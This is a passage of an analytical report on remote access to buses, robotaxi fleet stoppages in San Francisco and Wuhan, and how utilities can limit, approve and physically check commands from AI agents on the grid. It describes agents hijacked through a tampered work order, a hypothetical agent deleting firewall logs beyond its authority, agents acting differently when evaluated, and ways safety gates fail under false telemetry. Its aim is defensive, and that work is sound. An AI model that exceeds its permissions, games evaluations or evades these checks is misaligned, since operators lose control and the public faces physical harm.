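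### Buses that their manufacturer can reach

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo area, examined the connections of two of its electric buses to find out what outsiders could do to the vehicles. It tested a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old model from the Dutch company VDL inside a mountain, cut off from outside signals.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports little to worry about in the VDL bus, because it could not receive software updates remotely. The Yutong bus could receive them, and its manufacturer had access over the mobile network to the system controlling the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could therefore "in theory" stop the bus or put it out of action. The cameras had no internet connection and could not send pictures out.

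Fortune (2025) made Ruter's result sound more definite by reporting that the test of the buses showed "the manufacturer could remotely turn them off". Ruter described access that would make this possible but did not report stopping a bus, and it found no sign that Yutong had misused the access. Norway has about 850 Yutong buses, according to EVMagz, so misuse could affect far more than one vehicle.

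Yutong disputes the finding and denies that anyone could manipulate steering, braking or acceleration through its software, according to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025). That doesn't answer Ruter's concern, because a bus that loses power will stop even if nobody can control its steering, brakes or acceleration remotely. Yutong also claims, in Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, that it limits remote updates to comfort, interface and diagnostic functions and installs them only with the operator's approval. This claim conflicts more directly with Ruter's test. Ruter has the stronger evidence about what the connection can reach, because it examined one of the buses. Yutong may well be right about how it normally uses the connection, but a rule requiring approval protects the bus only if something on the bus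 enforces it.

The remedies were fairly simple because the bus has only one connection between its critical functions and the outside world. Ruter can cut that connection, and it is adding a mechanism that delays incoming signals so that staff can inspect an update before it reaches the bus. It is also developing firewalls and tightening its purchasing requirements. Ruter warns that the next generation of buses will be harder to secure because their systems will be more closely integrated.

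Ruter's experts also found flaws in an update platform that serves Yutong and other clients, and the platform's provider has since fixed them. Such a provider can serve the fleets of several manufacturers, so an operator that buys from two brands may still depend on one company's servers.

### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes a car requested confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing and didn't move until someone answered.

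In a timeline for California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that the first traffic signals went dark around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for about five hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests rose far above normal. Answers took longer, and some cars blocked junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

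For a rough estimate of the wait in such a queue, suppose that all of Waymo's 70 or so remote assistants were free to help San Francisco and that each request took one minute (an invented figure). If all 829 cars that drove in the affected area that day had requested help at once, the last would have waited almost 12 minutes. By then the first cars would have reached other dark signals and might have rejoined the queue.

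The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays worse than a shortage of staff alone would. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff then have to free the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

Between noon and 11 p.m. the 829 cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. That is about two stops per car, though KQED and the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, both reported it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Crews had to retrieve the other cars, about 60, by hand, and some of those had parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo points out that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic.

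Even so, a few cars caused harm because of where they were. SFCTA reports that at least three hindered the emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and robotaxis blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and KQED reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved themselves.

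Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars had difficulty. The company's timeline supports that view, since almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. Waymo had an even earlier warning at about 3 p.m., when it began calling cars back because its own facilities had lost power.

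Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there cross without sending a request. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Waymo's Chinmay Jain described the change to city supervisors as a way to "communicate to the fleet". This should shorten the queue in the next blackout. It also lets one message from the company change the behaviour of many cars at once, so the message needs the same protection as a software update.

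After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco. The mayor then asked for statewide standards for robotaxis during emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In November, Waymo reacted sooner, tracking a storm in advance and reducing its Bay Area fleet before pausing the service at about 11 a.m. as streets flooded. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026).

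### Wuhan, March 2026

The stoppage in Wuhan involved fewer cars but was worse for the people in them. On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across the city. Firstpost reports that at least 100 cars stopped. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026), and later attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure.

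Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes passengers stranded for hours and videos of other vehicles running into the stopped cars. In FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), one passenger reached customer service within seconds of pressing the emergency button, opened the door and walked away. Another, in 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), pressed the button repeatedly without success and had to call more than 20 times before anyone answered. Some cars had stopped on major ring roads, where it was not safe to walk away. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before traffic police came.

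The cause remains uncertain. According to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, the cars stopped where they were as a precaution after losing their connection to Baidu's cloud servers. This fits the simultaneous stops and what customer service told one passenger about a network fault. But FintecDaily noted in September that Baidu had published neither the cause nor the repairs. Nothing in these accounts points to an attack, though outsiders cannot check this.

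If the commentary is right, Waymo's cars in San Francisco could still reach the company, which had too few people to answer them, while Baidu's cars in Wuhan could not reach the company at all. In both cities, many cars waited in a traffic lane. Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard, and that a car should not count as fully able to drive itself if it pauses in a lane where a human driver would not.

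Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan and resumed it only in August, in three outlying districts. The incidents also affected other companies. China stopped authorising robotaxis for several months afterwards and lifted the suspension in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026).

### How a power cut spreads to traffic

San Francisco's blackout shows that driverless traffic depends on the grid in several ways. The power cut darkened the traffic signals, so the cars needed more remote help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which the cars need to ask for that help. Requests surged, so many cars must still have had a connection, but a longer outage could cut off more of them as backup batteries at the masts run down.

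Cars stuck in traffic can also run out of power, as some Waymos did in the traffic jam on 4 July. They needed towing, even though the grid was working. In a blackout, the depots may have no power for charging, so a car stuck for long enough could block the road until a tow truck moves it.

Restoring power also depends on traffic, because repair crews use the same roads. The robotaxi at the substation fire obstructed the response to the event that had disabled the signals. The published accounts do not show that it prolonged the blackout, but stopped cars could prolong an outage caused by an attack on the grid if they slowed repair crews. A blackout as wide as Spain's in 2025 would create the same problems in many cities at once, and a company's remote staff would have to divide their time among them.

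A fleet's effect on the grid is still small. If all 829 cars in San Francisco charged at once at a hypothetical 50 kilowatts each, they would draw about 41 megawatts, less than 4 per cent of the power that Great Britain lost in the first second of its 2019 outage. This could overload equipment near a depot but would be unlikely to disturb a national grid.

### Would a deliberate halt be worse?

A deliberate halt would probably last longer than the one in San Francisco, where nearly all the cars eventually drove on by themselves. Cars under an attacker's control might not move until the company had regained control or crews had removed them. Retrieving all 829 cars by hand would have required about 13 times as many retrievals as were made that night. It is hard to estimate how long this would take, because Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed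 traffic.

An attacker could also choose when to act, such as during rush hour or a major fire. Waymo had five hours between the first traffic signals going dark and the surge in requests, and in November it had a weather forecast. An attack would look more like the Wuhan incident, in which the cars stopped without any public warning.

The damage would be limited, however, because robotaxis make up a small share of traffic in most cities and other drivers can often get around a stopped car. A jam of a few hundred cars would be serious mainly for people who needed an ambulance or a fire engine while it lasted. The risk will grow if Waymo reaches its planned 20,000 cars, especially in cities where residents come to depend on them.

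Unsafe driving by a whole fleet would be far worse than a halt, but the evidence that it could happen is indirect. The construction-zone recall shows that thousands of cars can share a dangerous fault. Those errors happened one at a time, as individual cars met closed ramps, and the company could correct the software before most of the fleet had faced the same situation. But a corrupted update might cause errors across the fleet at once, unless the company released it to a few cars first or independent onboard controls overruled it.

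The company would also need time to recover after the roads were clear. Waymo could restart within a day because it knew why its cars had stopped. After an attack, the company would have to find out what the intruder had changed and show that every car was running the right software. Wuhan's four months without a full service may be a better guide to how long that takes.

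## What should an agent be allowed to do alone, and who approves the rest?

An agent should act alone only where its worst possible action would do little physical harm and people could undo it in time. A person should approve everything else, or set firm limits beforehand where events move too fast for approval. Approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the approver often depends on information from the agent.

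Official advice is more cautious. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners warns that language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions. It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in the decision before it has an effect. This wording still allows some unsupervised control. The warning about language models is nearly a ban, but it covers only safety in the engineering sense of preventing physical harm. Delaying a battery's charging by an hour is probably not a safety decision, but disconnecting a power line that supplies a town may be one, since blackouts can kill. The agencies leave operators to judge such cases.

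In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published a stricter guide to AI agents. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. Taken literally, this would rule out using agents for switching. However, the guide mainly concerns ordinary IT systems and refers readers to the December guidance for OT. Neither document is legally binding.

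NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) added ten voluntary practices in October for incidents in which highly capable agents exceed their instructions. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test such agents. Their definition of an incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, so it would not cover a hijacking. A utility could still use the advice on shutting an agent down.

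### From a list of actions to a set of permissions

A utility should start by listing everything the agent's access would let it do, which may be far more than its job requires. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and can change files anywhere on a company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider has no authority over them. A grid agent's list should therefore include deleting records, changing its own permissions and starting other agents, as well as switching equipment.

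The utility then ranks these actions by the worst physical damage they could cause, how hard they are to undo and how quickly the harm would follow. The Australian guide recommends ranking by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is the least useful of these against an attacker, because an agent that opens the wrong line once in a million commands during normal work might do so on the first command after someone hijacks it.

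The worst result also depends on the state of the grid. Opening one of the three lines into the example town does no harm when all are in service, but it causes a blackout when another is out for repair, so "open a line" should be ranked by the harm a blackout would do. Reversibility can also be a misleading guide to risk. Staff can usually reverse the opening of a line within minutes by closing the breaker, but closing it could kill a crew working on the line.

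After ranking the actions, the utility gives the agent the least access that does the job. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, is a useful guide, although it does not discuss AI agents. Under zero trust, a user or program is not trusted just because it is inside the network. The system checks who is asking for access and how risky the request is, on the assumption that an intruder has already got in. Permissions can be as narrow as a single data point, so an agent could read a transformer's temperature without being able to change its cooling fan settings.

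Old equipment makes such narrow permissions hard to enforce. The zero-trust guide notes that most OT networks operate without authentication, so a device may be unable to verify who sent a command. Where devices cannot check permissions, CISA recommends adding controls around them. For an agent, this could be a gateway that checks each request before passing it to the equipment. The network would also have to block any route around the gateway.

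The gateway, not the agent, should hold the equipment's passwords. The agent should have its own identity and cryptographic key, which it uses only to request actions from the gateway. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a registry of approved agents, refusing any agent or key that is not on it, and issuing credentials that expire when the job ends. The system should check permissions at every request, because permissions checked at start-up may have changed by the time the agent acts. CISA advises against connecting the identity systems of office and control networks, so an agent that works in both should have a separate identity in each.

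A separate identity lets staff cancel a hijacked agent's access without disrupting anything else, but it does not stop the agent from misusing the permissions it has. An agent also cannot leak a password it was never given. The standards for agent identities are still immature. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft, only proposes a project to demonstrate how existing standards could apply.

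Next come caps on the size, rate and area of the agent's actions. These matter because a ranking of single actions misses the effect of many small ones together. The most an agent can change before someone intervenes is

size of each action × actions per minute × minutes until someone stops it.

Suppose an agent controls batteries in the example town. It can raise their charging by 2 megawatts per command and send one command a minute, and operators need 15 minutes to notice a problem and stop it. The agent could add 30 megawatts of demand in that time. This would have little effect on a national grid, but it could overload a line in the town. The town's demand would rise from 100 to 130 megawatts, and if the two remaining lines kept sharing the load 60 to 40, the busier one would carry 78 megawatts, above its limit of 70. Capping the agent's total increase at 15 megawatts would keep that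 line's load to 69 megawatts.

The grid operator needs a cap on the total change that one vendor's agents can make together, as well as a cap on each agent. If fifty agents each added 15 megawatts at once, they would add 750 megawatts, a large part of the 1,000 megawatts that Britain's reserves covered in 2019. The vendor's own cloud should not be able to raise the combined cap.

The utility decides which actions need a person's approval. The Australian Signals Directorate says that system designers or operators, not the agent, should make this decision. If the agent could decide, anyone who hijacked it could have it classify a dangerous command as routine.

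### What this could look like at a utility

The limits in the following table are invented for illustration. In the battery row, the agent has more authority than any of the grid agents described earlier.

| Action | May the agent do it alone? | Limit | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read alarms and measurements | Yes | One district, from a copy of the data | The control-room manager, when granting access |
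| Run a study on a grid model | Yes | No connection to live equipment | Nobody |
| Propose a switching plan | Yes | Six proposals an hour | The operator on duty decides whether to use it |
| Increase battery charging | Yes, within the limit | 2 MW per command, one command a minute, 15 MW in total | The operator on duty sets the limit each shift and approves anything above it |
| Open a line | No | One named line; approval expires after ten minutes | The operator on duty, and a second operator if another line is out |
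| Close a line after repairs | No | One named line; approval expires after ten minutes | The operator on duty, after the crew confirms that everyone is clear |
| Change a relay's settings | No access | None needed | Engineering and safety reviewers; an engineer makes the change on site |
| Delete logs or change its own permissions | No access | None needed | Security staff, using separate accounts |

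Approval to open a line should cover only that exact command. If the agent changes the line or the time, the gateway should reject the command until an operator approves the change. Approval should expire after ten minutes because the grid may have changed since the operator checked it.

Under these rules, the tampered work order from earlier would produce only a proposal. The operator would see that another line was out for repair and would have to ask a colleague to confirm. They might still approve the proposal, but the attacker would have to mislead two people as well as the agent.

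The relay row follows the zero-trust guide's advice on changes to control systems. Engineering, safety, operations and maintenance reviewers examine each change, and staff back up the whole system before and after it. CISA also recommends a second proof of identity for changes to the logic of critical systems, and notes that OT sites commonly use physical presence for this. An agent cannot be physically present, so this requirement prevents it from making these changes even if someone has given it too many permissions.

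In an emergency, staff must be able to bypass these controls. CISA calls emergency access to OT "non-negotiable" and suggests special accounts with short lifespans and strict auditing. Only people should be able to use these accounts, because someone who hijacked an agent with emergency access could have it declare an emergency and bypass its limits.

A robotaxi company could draw up a similar table for its back-office agents. An agent might assign single trips by itself, while several people would need to review a software release or a message that changes how the whole fleet behaves. Stopping the fleet is harder to classify because stopping isn't always safe. The cars that stopped in Wuhan left passengers stranded on elevated roads. The agent could have authority to stop accepting new trips, while people decide whether to halt cars that are already moving.

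### How much is human approval worth?

Approval protects the grid only if the approver would notice a bad request. CISA warns that operators who rely too much on AI may miss critical safety information that the AI misses, and may misinterpret what it tells them. The agencies don't measure these risks, but Enline's figures imply a heavier workload, which suggests that operators do face pressure.

False alarms make this worse, because they distract operators and add to their mental load. CISA advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. Suppose an agent checks 1,000 pieces of equipment a day, of which two are really failing. It spots both but also wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the healthy ones. The operator gets about 22 alerts, of which 20 are false, and learns that an alert is usually wrong.

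Nearly all the requests an agent sends for approval are sensible. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, an operator who approves everything without looking will be right 99.9 per cent of the time. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence that operators check carefully. A utility could test its operators by mixing dangerous requests with normal ones in a training simulator and counting how many of the dangerous ones they refuse.

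Even a careful reviewer gives limited protection if the agent can keep asking. Suppose the reviewer catches 95 per cent of dangerous requests and each decision is independent. The chance that at least one of ten gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent.

For this reason the table limits proposals as well as actions. It would be even better to suspend the agent after its first clearly dangerous request until someone finds out why it made the request. Some of these requests would turn out to be mistakes rather than signs of compromise, but switching off an agent that only makes recommendations does little harm.

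The approver also needs information that the agent cannot change. An operator who reads only the agent's summary of a work order can only check whether the summary makes sense, and a hijacked agent's summary probably will. Calling the person who supposedly issued the order is a much better check. CISA suggests training staff to verify AI output with other sensors or their own senses, for example by taking a separate voltage reading. These checks are slow, so operators have to save them for the requests that could do the most harm.

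A second approver helps less when both approvers are likely to make the same mistakes. Two people who each miss 5 per cent of dangerous requests would together miss only 0.25 per cent if their mistakes were unrelated, but they may well make the same mistake if both are looking at the same false measurements. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. These approvers can also make the same mistakes, particularly if the agents share a model, as they did in the simulated nuclear plant.

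Anyone who approves an agent's actions should also know how to do the job without it. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and that taking part in decisions helps them keep those skills. Manual capability may already be limited. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026).

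The survey suggests that many organisations would struggle to do without automation for long, and so would be reluctant to switch off an agent they had come to depend on. It does not show that AI has eroded anyone's skills, since an organisation may lack the staff or equipment for manual work whether or not it uses AI. The question also sets a high standard, because "fully" excludes organisations that could keep most of their service going, and even Spain's 2025 blackout was largely over within a day.

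### When there is no time to ask

Approval works only if a person can understand the request and answer before the decision is due. If a remote assistant took three seconds to look at the camera picture and respond, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would go about 42 metres in that time.

The time available for grid decisions ranges from fractions of a second to months. Relays have to respond almost immediately, and the final collapse in Spain happened too quickly for an operator to approve anything. Operators have hours to review tomorrow's outages. CISA's December guidance includes a fictional example of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, which would give an engineer plenty of time to inspect the generator.

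Some companies may prefer to let an agent act while a person watches and can stop it. This is a much weaker safeguard than requiring approval. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. In the battery example, the person watching needed 15 minutes to intervene, and the cap provided most of the line's protection.

Requests for approval can also arrive faster than people can answer them. An operator who needs five minutes to check a request can handle 12 an hour. If a storm produces 30 in the first hour, 18 will still be waiting when that hour ends, and the operator will be tempted to hurry. Waymo's requests, which were meant as a safeguard, built up in much the same way in San Francisco and contributed to the traffic jam.

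One decision can also cover many actions, as it does when Waymo marks an area as blacked out. Before a storm, a utility could approve a plan that lists which equipment an agent may adjust, by how much and until when. This gives the operator time to think, but a hijacker who gains control of the agent after the approval can do anything the plan allows. Pre-approved plans should therefore be small and expire quickly, and software should still check each command against the current state of the grid.

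### Should agents get more authority?

Speed is a weaker argument for giving language-model agents more autonomy than the shortage of staff or the growing complexity of the grid. The fastest protections, such as relays and generator governors, already act without people, and they follow fixed rules that engineers can test in advance. CISA warns that AI systems may be too slow for the strictest timing requirements in operational technology. An agent that has to read, plan and run a study is unlikely to replace a relay.

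An agent might help more with problems that develop over minutes. In Spain, the grid collapsed roughly half an hour after the first measures against the oscillations. A fast warning that those measures were raising the voltage might have helped. Operators had time to act on a warning, so the agent would not have needed the authority to switch anything itself.

Attackers' speed is a somewhat better argument for letting agents act alone. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from industry, government and the security community, reports that attackers using AI are moving faster than traditional defences can keep up with. It recommends support for AI-based defences in OT. An agent that could cut off a suspicious laptop in seconds would be useful. Giving it authority to disconnect control equipment is riskier.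 CISA warns that aggressively isolating OT systems can disrupt critical processes or cause safety incidents, and anyone who hijacked the agent could disconnect the equipment too.

Staff shortages are a good reason to use agents, but not necessarily to let them execute commands. CAISO's agents speed up outage reviews by reading and comparing documents, and a person still makes the final decision. A utility with too few people to check an agent's recommendations probably also has too few to supervise an agent that acts alone.

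Complexity is a stronger reason to let software act alone. A grid with hundreds of thousands of batteries and car chargers needs more small adjustments than operators could approve one by one, and each has little effect, so it makes sense for people to approve limits and let software work within them. That software may not need to be an AI agent. CISA advises operators to consider first whether an established technology meets the need, and a conventional program with fixed rules cannot follow instructions hidden in a document.

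The evidence favours agents that only recommend when to switch lines. The best-documented benefits do not require an agent to do the switching itself, and letting it do so sharply increases the possible harm. Battery charging within a tight cap is a more reasonable place to start giving agents control, and a utility could learn from it without putting a town's supply at risk.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends increasing an agent's independence in stages and reducing it after failures. A year of good recommendations justifies an increase only if somebody tried to hijack the agent during that year. The directorate also warns in its guide that some agents behave differently when they are being evaluated. Before each increase in authority, a utility should therefore test the agent under attack and assess the worst it could do with its new permissions. If the supplier replaces the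 underlying model, the agent should go back to only making recommendations until it has passed those tests again.

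## Can a physical check stop an unsafe grid command?

A physical check can stop a command that would overload a line or cut off part of the grid, regardless of why the agent proposed it. The check predicts the command's effect from a model of the grid, so it can approve a dangerous command if the model is wrong. The published tests described here all used simulated grids, most of them small.

A utility sets an agent's permissions and caps in advance, whereas a physical check tests each command against the state of the grid just before release.

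### How a safety gate works

The agent proposes a command but has no access to the equipment. A network twin, a computer model of the grid, calculates what the command would do, starting from the current state estimate. The safety gate releases the command only if the predicted result is within the grid's limits.

Engineers were working on physical checks of grid commands before language-model agents existed. *Runtime Semantic Security Analysis to Detect and Mitigate Control-Related Attacks* (Lin, Slagell and colleagues, 2018) describes software that picked control commands out of network traffic and calculated whether each would overload a line. On a grid model with 2,736 nodes, this took about a fifth of a second, with false alarms in about 0.78 per cent of cases and misses in 0.01 per cent.

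In August 2026 Rafy applied the idea to language-model agents in a prototype called TwinGridShield. Its release rule is

G(x, a) = 1 if a is well formed and f(x, a) is in S, and 0 otherwise.

Here x is the current state of the grid, a is the proposed command, f(x, a) is the state the twin predicts and S is the set of safe states. The gate releases the command only when G is 1. A state is safe if the network stays connected, no line carries more than its rating and every generator stays within its limits. Caps also limit how much demand the agent may disconnect, in total and among critical customers.

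A well-formed command is one of four kinds: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect part of the demand at one node, or do nothing. It must name real equipment and use numbers within the permitted range.

The tampered work order meets only the first half of this rule. The command to open the town's 60-megawatt line is well formed, because the line exists and an agent is allowed to ask to open it. But the twin predicts that the one remaining line would then carry all 100 megawatts, 30 above its limit. That state is outside S, so the breaker stays closed.

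The gate never processes the work order's text, so persuasive wording cannot affect its decision. It also treats an honest mistake the same way as an attack.

When the gate refuses a command, it lists the limits the command would have broken and refers the matter to a human operator or a separately certified controller. An operator who sees that a line would have carried 100 megawatts against a limit of 70 can check where the work order came from. TwinGridShield also logs every decision. Each entry includes a code calculated from that entry and the previous entry's code, so editing an old entry leaves a mismatch that an investigator can find.

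In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), Zhang, Shen and colleagues instead penalise a grid controller during training when it breaks voltage or line limits. The penalties make unsafe commands less likely but do not block them.

### Zero unsafe releases

Rafy tested the gate on a standard grid model with 14 nodes, five generators and 20 lines. A program proposed commands at random, rather than a language model. Rafy set the chance of an unsafe command at 84 per cent in each of 500 attacked trials and 6 per cent in each of 500 normal ones. The 421 unsafe proposals in the attacked trials therefore reflect that setting and do not measure how easily anyone could hijack a real language model.

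The same proposals then went through four different policies. The figures for normal trials in the table follow from Rafy's totals.

| Policy | Unsafe commands released in 500 attacked trials | Unsafe commands released in 500 normal trials |
|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 421 | 40 |
| Check the format | 421 | 40 |
| Filter suspicious text | 210 | 40 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 | 0 |

The format check stopped nothing because every unsafe command was well formed. The text filter, which looks for visible signs of an injected instruction, stopped about half of the unsafe commands in the attacked trials. It stopped none of the 40 unsafe commands in normal trials, which contained no hostile text. TwinGridShield blocked all 461 unsafe commands and released every safe one. Nearly all its checks took less than half a millisecond, although a larger grid would need more time.

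Rafy used the same grid model to decide which commands were unsafe and which to release, so only a programming error could have produced a failure. The result of zero failures shows that the software applies its rule as written, which is worth checking, but it cannot show that the rule describes a real grid correctly.

Rafy acknowledges this dependence and gives a short proof that no released command can take the grid outside S if every request passes through the gate, the equipment obeys only released commands, and the twin predicts the relevant quantities exactly. A utility can largely secure the first two conditions by controlling access to its equipment, but the twin's predictions are never quite exact.

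The more informative experiment therefore introduced deliberate errors into the twin. When actual demand at each node differed from the twin's figures by up to 20 per cent either way, the gate released 5.63 per cent of the truly unsafe commands. When actual line ratings were 20 per cent below the modelled ones, it released 30.09 per cent. Overstating the ratings by only 5 per cent let through about a tenth of unsafe commands. The demand errors partly cancelled out, while the rating errors all made the grid look stronger than it was.

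If one of the town's lines could carry only 56 megawatts but the records listed its limit as 70, the gate would release a command that put 65 megawatts on that line. A relay might then disconnect it.

It would probably be better to check the ratings of the most heavily loaded lines, and apply larger margins only where the records are doubtful, than to treat every line as 20 per cent weaker than its record. Rafy notes that such margins reduce unsafe releases but lead to more safe commands being refused. In the town, a 20 per cent margin would lower the limit to 56 megawatts, below the 60 that the busier line already carries. The gate would then refuse every command that left this flow in place, including the command to do nothing.

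### What a simple model leaves out

TwinGridShield uses a DC power flow, a simplified calculation that covers active power but not voltage or reactive power. Rising voltage caused the blackout in Spain and Portugal, so this version of the gate could not have detected that danger. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which the simplification produced errors of up to 35 per cent. They used the full AC calculation instead and saved time by limiting how many steps the computer takes to reach a solution.

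Even an AC calculation usually describes only the state the grid settles into after a command. In *Securing Substations through Command Authentication Using On-the-fly Simulation of Power System Dynamics*, Mashima, Chen and colleagues show what can happen before then by disconnecting one generator in a 37-node model. In the settled state, the busiest line was at 81 per cent of its capacity and all the voltages were normal. But a simulation of the first 30 seconds showed the frequency dropping from 60 to 58.62 cycles per second before it recovered. The frequency was below 59 for more than seven seconds, while the reliability standard they used allows only a tenth of a second below that level.

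Mashima and colleagues propose holding each command at the substation until the check finishes. The check took about one second on the small model, and for a model with 2,000 nodes the simulation alone took around ten seconds. After some generator failures, the small grid could tolerate a delay of only about 0.9 seconds in the corrective commands, so some commands would have to go through unchecked. The delay matters less for an agent that proposes maintenance switching, where a ten-second wait is harmless.

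The release rule can also block helpful commands when a grid is already overloaded. Suppose the town's busier line has failed and the other is carrying all 100 megawatts. An agent proposes disconnecting 20 megawatts of demand, which would reduce the flow to 80. TwinGridShield would reject the command because 80 is still above the limit of 70.

Mashima and colleagues avoid this by simulating the grid with and without the command, and blocking the command only if it makes things worse. In five simulated generator failures, their rule released every legitimate recovery command. It also flagged 83 per cent of the stray switching commands they added in 100 further runs, and those it missed caused no instability. A gate for AI agents would benefit from the same comparison, especially as operators are most likely to want an agent's help during a disturbance. Without that comparison, people would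 have to send the recovery commands themselves.

### When the agent and the gate share a false picture

All these checks rely on a description of the grid, usually the same one the agent uses. Suppose the utility's records wrongly show the town's third line as back in service. The agent proposes opening the 60-megawatt line. The twin calculates that two lines will remain, each carrying perhaps 50 megawatts, so the gate approves the command. But only one line remains, and the town loses power. The gate added no protection because it relied on the same incorrect record as the agent.

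This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. The *Interim Report* (2003) on the blackout of 14 August 2003, which hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people, begins its account of that day with an example. Shortly after noon, almost four hours before the blackout, inaccurate input data made a regional coordinator's state estimator ineffective.

The tools can also stop working, as in the losses of energy management functions that NERC counted. A gate without a fresh state estimate should block the agent's commands until it gets one.

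Both older designs tried to give the checker its own information. Lin and colleagues compared the control centre's readings with readings taken directly from substation sensors. Mashima and colleagues advised running the checker on a separate machine that collects its own data, in case an intruder controls the main SCADA server.

*Agreement Is Not Assurance*, a November 2026 study by Qianxue Xia of the University of Arkansas, measures how much independent information helps a gate for AI agents. Xia simulated a local network with 123 nodes and 26 solar installations, using one model for the true grid and a separate one for the operator's picture of it. Each of the 1,654 requests was to let some solar installations export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. A request was unsafe if it would push the voltage anywhere more than 5 per cent above normal. Xia chose only requests close to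 that limit, which makes the test harder than everyday operation.

The standard gate in this study, which used a full AC twin and the usual statistical tests for bad data, was better than TwinGridShield. It approved 3 per cent of unsafe requests and refused 3 per cent of safe ones when the data was genuine, but approved 95 per cent of unsafe requests when telemetry from the solar installations was false. Such telemetry often passes through inverter vendors' cloud services, some of which have had serious flaws.

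Xia then built a gate that also uses smart meters, whose readings reach the operator by a separate route. The gate reads up to four meters where the request should raise the voltage most and adds the predicted rise to each reading. For example, if the state estimate puts the voltage at one house 2.5 per cent above normal and the twin predicts a rise of 2 points, the total is 4.5 per cent and the standard gate approves. But if the meter at the house shows 4 per cent, the true total would be 6 per cent, and the new gate refuses. When the readings look acceptable, the new gate first allows a quarter or half of the request, then checks that the voltage responds as predicted before it allows the rest.

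| Gate | Unsafe requests approved with false telemetry | Safe requests refused with honest data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95% | 3% |
| Standard, with a margin of 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| Standard, with a margin of 1% | 22% | 100% |
| Independent meters | 3.1% | 22% |

Making the standard gate stricter worked poorly because a margin large enough to stop most of the unsafe requests also stopped every safe one. The meters provided much more protection and blocked far fewer safe requests.

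Refusing 22 per cent of safe requests would still annoy operators, but the rate would be lower in everyday use. Every safe request in the test was within 1 per cent of the limit, and Xia reports that the meter check almost never refuses safe requests further from it. A utility could use the meters only for close cases, though it would have to wait minutes for on-demand readings to arrive.

Adding meters reduces unsafe approvals, though with diminishing returns. Under false telemetry, the gate approved 19 per cent of unsafe requests with one meter and 0.2 per cent with sixteen. But the share of safe requests it refused rose from 11 to 37 per cent, because each extra meter adds another chance that a small measurement error will push a reading over the limit.

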